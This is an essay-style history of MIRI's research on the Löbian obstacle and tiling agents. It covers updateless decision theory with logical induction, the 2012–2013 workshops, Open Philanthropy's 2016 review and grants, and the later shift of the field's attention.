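A realistic agent would also be uncertain about the results of calculations, as a logical inductor is. This creates a new problem for UDT, which judges every action by the agent's earliest beliefs. A logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, so it isn't clear that the agent should commit to acting on them.

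Demski and colleagues study this with a variant of Omega's game. The coin now has an unknown bias, with every value equally likely, and Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses. If Omega's payment depends only on what the agent would have done after those same tosses, the best policy is to use them and pay whenever the estimated chance of heads is below 10/11. If Omega averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, the best policy is to ignore them and always pay. So UDT uses the evidence exactly when Omega does. The hope is that UDT could treat the results of its own calculations the same way, and so move away from its poor starting point whenever that would benefit it.

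Nobody has yet proved a tiling theorem for UDT with logical induction. Demski and Martín Soto worked out conditions under which a version of UDT runs on logical induction, but the version was not very good. Sam Eisenstat's construction, in an appendix to *Understanding Trust*, reinterprets a logical inductor's changes in belief as ordinary Bayesian updates, which at least gives UDT something to treat as an observation. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a few further conditions would be enough for a tiling theorem.

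Demski returned to the prior in *Coherent Care* (2026), where he also tries to say more precisely which decision problems are fair. A problem may run the agent's decision procedure on one or more situations and react to the results, but may not read its source code. The agent's beliefs about its situation should also match the problem it is really in. UDT defines an optimal procedure for every problem that meets his preferred version of this condition, but the procedure differs between problems because somebody has to supply the prior. Causal and evidential decision theory need only the agent's beliefs at the time. Demski accepts that this is a real drawback of UDT, and a serious one where trust between humans and AI is at stake, since the two may not even describe the world in the same terms.

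### Later attempts

Demski presented a second paper, "Communication & Trust", in 2025. According to notes he posted on GitHub (abramdemski 2025), the idea came from Scott Garrabrant, who suggested after a talk that instances of UDT might communicate with one another. Demski's first informal proof was wrong, and he used the language model Claude 4 to help work out the details of a new one. The earlier theorems treated self-modifying actions as a special class with known, certain effects. In the new paper, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation. Demski calls the paper an incremental improvement in his *Understanding Trust Project Update* (January 2026).

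*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, which appeared online in 2026, makes a more ambitious claim. It names no author and nobody appears to have reviewed it, so its longer proofs need checking, but its starting point is easy to verify. The proof of the third theorem uses faith in joint argmax once, at line 3. If the agent's expectation falls short there by ε, self-modification can look at most ε better than leaving itself alone. In the example of left and right, the shortfall and the advantage of forcing the choice were both 10.

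The rest of the argument tries to show that learning makes the shortfall disappear. The agent faces the same choices repeatedly and is of a kind that Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer described in 2023. Such an agent keeps testing any rule whose predicted reward is higher than the agent's own estimate, until the rule's results show that the prediction was too high. The paper argues that the average shortfall over all rounds then tends to 0.

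For the other steps to hold too, the paper at first assumes that the agent's beliefs about its choice at o′ don't depend on its choice at o. In its example of what goes wrong otherwise, action 1 at o is worth 0.9 or 0.2 and action 2 is worth 0.8 or 0.1, depending on the choice at o′, so action 1 is better either way. But if choosing action 1 goes with the bad choice at o′ and action 2 with the good one, UDT 1.0 expects 0.2 from action 1 and 0.8 from action 2. UDT was designed to take such links between choices into account, so assuming them away is a large concession.

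The paper offers two ways to avoid it. One replaces independence with a condition that the agent can check for itself, but the agent may then settle in a set of situations that does not include the best one. The other makes the agent try every pair of unmodified actions infinitely often, though ever more rarely. The agent can do this without making an irreversible modification, because it tests pretending to make the modification together with the choice that the modification would have forced.

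Even if all the proofs are correct, the result concerns averages. An agent whose average preference for self-modification tends to 0 may still strictly prefer to modify itself in infinitely many rounds, as long as those rounds become rare enough. One such round can end the series, since the modified agent may no longer follow the same rule. An agent that has to try every pair of actions will sometimes try the worst pair. The theorem still allows only one forced choice per modification, and it leaves open the case of a successor that runs its own logical inductor instead of sharing its parent's.

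Demski has since turned to a version of that case. MATS's *Abram Demski*, which describes the projects he supervises for that research training programme, outlines a project that uses one logical inductor to represent humanity's scientific and philosophical progress and another to represent the progress of AI, in order to study when one should trust the other. The agents in this project update on what they learn. In a later version of the page, the aim is still to clarify when humans can justifiably trust AI, and Demski hopes that the theory will eventually yield advice for engineers who build language models. Meanwhile, he is trying to guess that advice so that others can test it on current systems.

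## What the obstacle did to the research programme

When Demski advertised for collaborators in November 2024, he wrote that he knew of no one else who had worked on tiling in the past and still did. Eleven years earlier, the problem had taken up much of MIRI's research. MIRI's lists of workshops and papers make the change fairly easy to date, but how much of it the Löbian obstacle caused is harder to establish, because deep learning, shorter timelines and funders' views also affected the programme.

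### The workshops of 2012 and 2013

Work on the obstacle began before the research programme did. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff spent part of the summer of 2009 on it, when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute and mostly did outreach. MIRI turned to technical research in early 2013 because its leaders thought they had done enough outreach for the time being, and Löb's theorem had little to do with the decision. In a conversation that October, published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, a MIRI representative added that technical problems attracted more gifted people than questions of strategy, and gave MIRI more traction with academics.

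The work on self-reference influenced how MIRI organised its research. In November 2012 MIRI held an experimental workshop with Yudkowsky, Christiano from Berkeley, and Herreshoff and Barasz from Google. They found the probabilistic reflection principle in one week, which persuaded MIRI to plan the following year around workshops.

MIRI's descriptions of that week differ. MIRI's *Research Workshops* presents the week's work as a line of attack on the Löbian obstacle. But MIRI's announcement in March 2013 described the result as a way around the classical paradoxes of self-reference, and added that a similar approach might get around Löb's theorem, "but this has not yet been explored" (MIRI 2013). Yudkowsky recalled that Christiano arrived with the idea, according to a quotation in MIRI's *Greetings from The Executive Director*. The March 2013 announcement is the earlier account and probably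 the better guide to what the four were doing, and it gives the obstacle a smaller part.

The workshop of April 2013 lasted three weeks and had twelve participants. The original four were joined by Fallenstein, Armstrong and Daniel Dewey from Oxford, Critch from Berkeley, Jacob Steinhardt and Jessica Taylor from Stanford, Patrick LaVictoire from Wisconsin and the mathematician Qiaochu Yuan. MIRI wanted to learn which of its open problems were easiest to make progress on. The most progress came on Christiano's probabilistic reflection, Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, and LaVictoire's work on cooperation between programs, which he had begun before the workshop. Only Fallenstein's work was aimed directly at the obstacle.

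Four more workshops followed in 2013. Those in July, November and December dealt with self-reflective agents, and the one in September dealt with decision theory. The July workshop also covered logical uncertainty, and its main result came from that half of the agenda, which drew on Demski's earlier work on assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. The result proved that a method can learn to be certain of every true Π1 statement and still end up giving probability zero to true statements of the next level of complexity.

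Work on the obstacle took considerable researcher time for such a small organisation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper took about two months of it, and at the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time staff, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher. MIRI kept working on the obstacle and looked for writers who could explain open problems so that researchers would not have to.

The workshops also brought in fewer outside contributors than MIRI had hoped. Thirty-five researchers attended in 2013, and first-time attendees typically rated their happiness with the visit at 8.5 out of 10, but MIRI reported that attending had led to less independent work than expected. The participants were mostly under 30, and only three were assistant professors or above. Established researchers complained that MIRI's problems were not formal enough, or that understanding them took more effort than they were willing to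 make.

### One topic among several

Fallenstein and Nate Soares, who had both attended workshops in 2013, were working at MIRI by the end of 2014 and wrote its research agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014). The agenda divided the design of highly reliable agents into four topics: realistic models of the world, decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection, which concerns trust in smarter successors. It listed eight technical problems under these topics. Two belong to Vingean reflection, and one of those is the Löbian obstacle.

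Soares and Fallenstein argued that people will probably not specify a superintelligent system directly, but will build a system that goes on to create one. The outcome therefore depends on how well the first system judges its successors. Existing methods could verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but verifying an artificial general that runs a whole war and invents its own strategies would be a different problem. Soares and Fallenstein expected readers to object that practical agents would not reason in formal logic. They answered that engineers already use formal methods when they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software, and that many of the same difficulties had reappeared in early probabilistic logics.

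MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists the agenda's six supporting papers, one for each of its main problem areas. Only "Vingean Reflection" deals mainly with trust in successors. The others cover corrigibility (designing agents that let people correct them), decision theory, logical uncertainty, world-models and learning human values.

A rough count of what MIRI listed at different times gives an idea of how the obstacle's share of the work changed.

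| What MIRI listed | Number | Mainly about the obstacle or self-reflective reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops, November 2012 to December 2013 | 6 | 5, counting the mixed ones |
| Papers and technical notes, 2013 | 12 | At least 5 |
| Supporting papers for the 2014 agenda | 6 | 1 |
| Introductory workshops, 2015 | 6 | 1 |
| Results sent to Open Philanthropy for review, 2016 | 5 | 1 |
| Workshops, 2016 to July 2018 | 13 | 1 |

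The five works of 2013 are Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper and four notes on descending theories, parametric polymorphism and the procrastination paradox. The paper on probabilistic reflection could be counted as a sixth, since MIRI called probabilistic reflection both an open problem and a possible route to tiling agents.

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the lists were drawn up for different purposes. The table also classifies logical induction, one of the five results of 2016, as work on logical uncertainty, although that result includes a theorem about self-trust. Counting every result with some bearing on self-trust would show a gentler decline. Even so, within a year of the December 2013 workshop, the obstacle went from being the main subject of the workshops to about a sixth of the agenda.

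Discussion among outsiders declined too. The *Tiling Agents* page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this work first appeared, lists 16 posts up to May 2025. The 2013 announcement of the tiling paper drew 259 comments, more than the other 15 posts combined. The page lists no posts between July 2015 and June 2018, or between August 2018 and March 2023. Readers choose which posts to list, so the gaps are only a rough sign of how much research was done.

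### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy commissioned the closest outside examination of this research so far. It asked MIRI for its best results from the previous 18 months and received five. Four concerned logical uncertainty, and the fifth, Fallenstein and Kumar's implementation of model polymorphism, concerned reflective reasoning. At Open Philanthropy's request, MIRI favoured work by newer staff, partly to avoid older work with Christiano, who was by then an Open Philanthropy adviser.

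Christiano, Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei took part as technical advisers. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student from outside. Dewey, who had become its programme officer for risks from advanced AI, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. So three of the twelve people at the April 2013 workshop were now helping to judge the work that followed it.

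The reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers' discussion suggested that its total volume was about what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers generally did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial to making AI safe, and they agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Open Philanthropy called its judgement of the agenda's relevance particularly tentative. Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic.

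The paper on model polymorphism was the exception on technical quality. An external reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) called its results an important milestone towards the formal analysis of systems with some understanding of themselves. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project. As far as the reviewer knew, no earlier system could support a tower of reflective reasoning of any chosen depth in a general-purpose logic on a computer. The reviewer also noted that Fallenstein and Kumar did not seem to have written a proof checker inside HOL, which a self-updating system would need.

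Two of the advisers also reviewed the paper, and both doubted that the obstacle would matter in practice. One thought it was probably not a problem for agents that reason with probabilities and judge their own reliability from the kind of evidence people use. But this adviser rated the work about as promising as other safety research, and thought that anyone who considered the question closed had probably not engaged with MIRI's argument. The other adviser expected future agents to rely on heuristics and use logic only when it helped, and called the work less promising than usual. If theorem-proving agents did arrive, this adviser saw easier solutions, such as adding enough soundness axioms for any finite number of generations, or letting an agent improve only certain parts of itself.

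The reviewers therefore rated the work on the obstacle highly as logic but doubted its value as safety research. Their praise counts against the idea that the negative result had left MIRI doing unproductive mathematics, since the paper that impressed people was the one that addressed that result most directly. It does not weaken the broader worry that MIRI was doing good work on the wrong problem.

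Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, answered the advisers point by point. He agreed with most of the first adviser's points, including that principled reasoning with probabilities would probably not meet an analogous problem, since people more or less trust themselves most of the time. MIRI wanted to turn that intuition into a theory. He said that MIRI had tried modular self-improvement and quickly found that it did not help. Adding a finite number of soundness axioms, he wrote, would treat the symptom, but MIRI was using the symptom to find out what was wrong with its best models of abstract reasoning. To the adviser who expected heuristics, he replied that a heuristic that approximates something that cannot work will probably not work well either.

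Soares thought the real disagreement was over whether a smarter-than-human system would be very hard to align without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and whether basic research could influence which kind of AI came first. He believed both, and neither belief depends on Löb's theorem. Someone who rejected both would have little reason to fund this research even if the obstacle were genuine.

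He had also predicted the reviews. He gave the model polymorphism paper a 10 per cent chance of a good verdict from outsiders and a 65 per cent chance of an indifferent one, so the external review was better than he expected. He thought a paper applying reflective oracles to game theory would have impressed reviewers more, and had offered it, but it was not among the five.

### The grants of 2016, 2017 and 2019

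After the review, Open Philanthropy decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. It gave $500,000 for one year instead, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. Open Philanthropy said it made this grant because its assessment might be wrong, few people worked on the subject, and MIRI had helped to define the problem of aligning an AI's values with people's. It also wanted to compensate MIRI for the staff time the review had taken.

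MIRI (2016) said the grant, the largest it had received, would support both of its research agendas, including the newer one on machine learning.

The next grant, in October 2017, was much larger, at $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for the increase. First, an outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with such credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. Second, it had made several other grants in the field, so it worried less that a large sum would look like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. On balance, its advisers' views still left it sceptical of the research, but the claim that the work had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable now seemed much more robust.

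MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) describes the grant as half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend, given on condition that other donors supplied the rest. In February 2019 Open Philanthropy added $2,652,500 over two years, bringing the total for the three grants to about $6.9 million. All three were for general support, so none paid specifically for work on the obstacle or the work that replaced it.

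MIRI's largest grants followed logical induction, a result about logical uncertainty. The most admired paper on the Löbian obstacle had secured only a modest sum. If the obstacle led MIRI to logical induction, it was indirectly responsible for the larger grants. The people involved have given a partial account of whether it did.

### How logical induction and reflective oracles came about

Soares described how logical induction originated in the same month that MIRI published it. MIRI's researchers had two separate methods. One, from the paper "Inductive Coherence", respected known relations between mathematical claims, so that claims known to exclude one another never received probabilities adding up to more than 1. The other learned from patterns, such as the frequencies of digits in π. Neither was remarkable alone, but the simple ways of achieving the two aims were incompatible, and attempts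 to combine them led to logical induction.

Löb's theorem plays no part in that story. The problem of assigning probabilities to logical sentences also had its own literature, which Soares and Fallenstein trace back to the 1950s and 1960s, and Demski had proposed a solution in 2012. Soares cared about the problem mainly because an AI that picks the best action is in effect searching for an input that gives a large output from an enormous function it cannot compute. Such a system needs a sensible way to be uncertain about calculations, whether or not it ever builds a successor.

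But the two problems were related. Soares called reasoning about oneself a special case of reasoning with limited powers of deduction, where existing ideal models such as AIXI clearly do not apply. He described logical induction as a recent success in avoiding the paradoxes of self-reference. Soares and Fallenstein had expected something like this in the 2014 agenda. They conceded that studying self-improvement before logical uncertainty might seem premature, but said the study could reveal what kind of uncertain reasoning an agent needs. On this evidence, the obstacle gave MIRI a demanding test for theories of logical uncertainty and another motive to find one. It was not the source of the problem or the method, and self-trust was not one of the two properties that Garrabrant and his colleagues designed their algorithm to have.

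The link to reflective oracles is closer. The oracles grew out of the probabilistic logic that MIRI hoped would get around the obstacle, and their inventors, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, had all attended the April 2013 workshop. Looking back in 2024, Demski presented the oracles as a step towards tiling, but he did not help invent them. The inventors presented them as a foundation for game theory, and Soares cited them in 2016 for their results in that field. The obstacle probably led the three researchers to the tools they used, but they applied those tools to a problem that had long existed independently of it.

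Work on cooperation between programs is the hardest to attribute to the obstacle. Slepnev's discovery and LaVictoire's early work involve Löb's theorem, as the tiling problem does, but they came from the question of how programs that read each other's code should play the Prisoner's Dilemma. By contrast, without the obstacle nobody would have looked for the three constructions of 2012 and 2013, model polymorphism and its implementation in HOL4, or Demski's theorems about updateless agents.

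### Deep learning, timelines and a change of strategy

The order of events helps to separate the obstacle's effect from other influences. The first shift, in 2014 and 2015, was from the obstacle to neighbouring theory. Of MIRI's six introductory workshops in 2015, three were on decision theory, two on logical uncertainty and one on Vingean reflection. Deep learning cannot easily explain this shift, because MIRI announced its machine-learning agenda only in May 2016. Nor can Open Philanthropy's money, which came later still. The most likely causes are that the logical versions of the problem had yielded partial solutions, each with an awkward drawback, and that any better solution would clearly need a theory of logical uncertainty, which was missing.

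Work on the obstacle continued on a smaller scale. In 2016 MIRI held a workshop on self-reference in theorem provers, and according to Soares, MIRI was advertising for a full-time researcher to study reflection in type theory, the kind of logic many modern provers are based on. Kumar's follow-up project had meanwhile run into practical problems with HOL, which needed more development. MIRI wanted to encourage the builders of verification tools to work on programs that change, and never aimed to build an AI out of theorem provers.

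The second shift was towards machine learning. The later version of MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists four meetings on machine learning and AI safety between August 2016 and April 2017. Their subjects included how systems learn concepts and how to limit the side effects of their actions. Work on agent foundations continued. Veterans of the earlier workshops met in November 2016, and one of their topics was a version of the tiling question that does not involve proofs: which decision theories result when agents modify themselves.

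In 2018 Demski and Garrabrant reframed the older work in "Embedded Agency", a series of essays about agents that are part of the world they reason about. It treats the Löbian obstacle as one case of what they call robust delegation, in which an agent must hand its goals to something more capable than itself. A person who builds an AI is in the same position as an AI that builds a successor. The new framing widened the subject, since a delegate may also misunderstand the goals or pursue a measure of success that differs from what the delegator wanted. The obstacle became one of many open questions, none of which required the agents to prove theorems.

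MIRI's later changes of course had other causes, and they are not evidence that its researchers had given up because of Löb's theorem. Late in 2018 MIRI announced new research directions that involved more programming, and said it would keep most of the results private. In 2020 it reported that this new work had largely failed. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time, and it closed the agent foundations team later that year.

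Demski also attributed the shortage of people partly to how soon they expect powerful AI. In 2024 he wrote that tiling results remain very theoretical and far from giving concrete, non-obvious advice to people who build AI, so anyone who expects powerful systems soon has a reason to work on something else. He still thought that more people should work on tiling, and that focused effort could improve the results significantly.

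### Where the participants went

Most of the people at the April 2013 workshop went on to work on AI safety, but few worked on tiling. Fallenstein, Taylor, LaVictoire and Critch all worked for MIRI at some point. By November 2017, when MIRI held a workshop on how its agenda related to Christiano's research, Critch had moved to Berkeley, Taylor was working independently and Christiano was at OpenAI. Christiano returned to a form of self-trust with his heuristic estimators in 2022. Steinhardt and Dewey had helped evaluate MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy. Armstrong, at Oxford, developed utility indifference, an attempt to design agents with no incentive to cause or prevent a change to their own goals. Herreshoff was still at Google in late 2016 and took part in MIRI's machine-learning workshops.

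Several people thus came to AI safety through the obstacle and then found other problems more pressing. This is some evidence against absorption, since they did not work on the obstacle for long. It is only weak evidence for redirection, because many of them would probably have come to AI safety anyway. Christiano brought his own idea to the first workshop, and others came because MIRI had invited them.

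Demski first took part in July 2013, as a student at the University of Southern California, and joined MIRI several years later. He posted "Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding" on LessWrong on 8 August 2024. That November he had no grant for his work on tiling and asked readers for small donations. He also offered to lead a project at AI Safety Camp, a research programme that would run from January to April 2025 and asked participants for ten hours a week. More people worked on tiling after that. James Payor, whose lemma Demski prefers to Löb's theorem, posted a small tiling result in May 2025, and Demski wrote *Understanding Trust* that year with Hsia and Rapoport. By 2026 he was supervising students on related questions at MATS.
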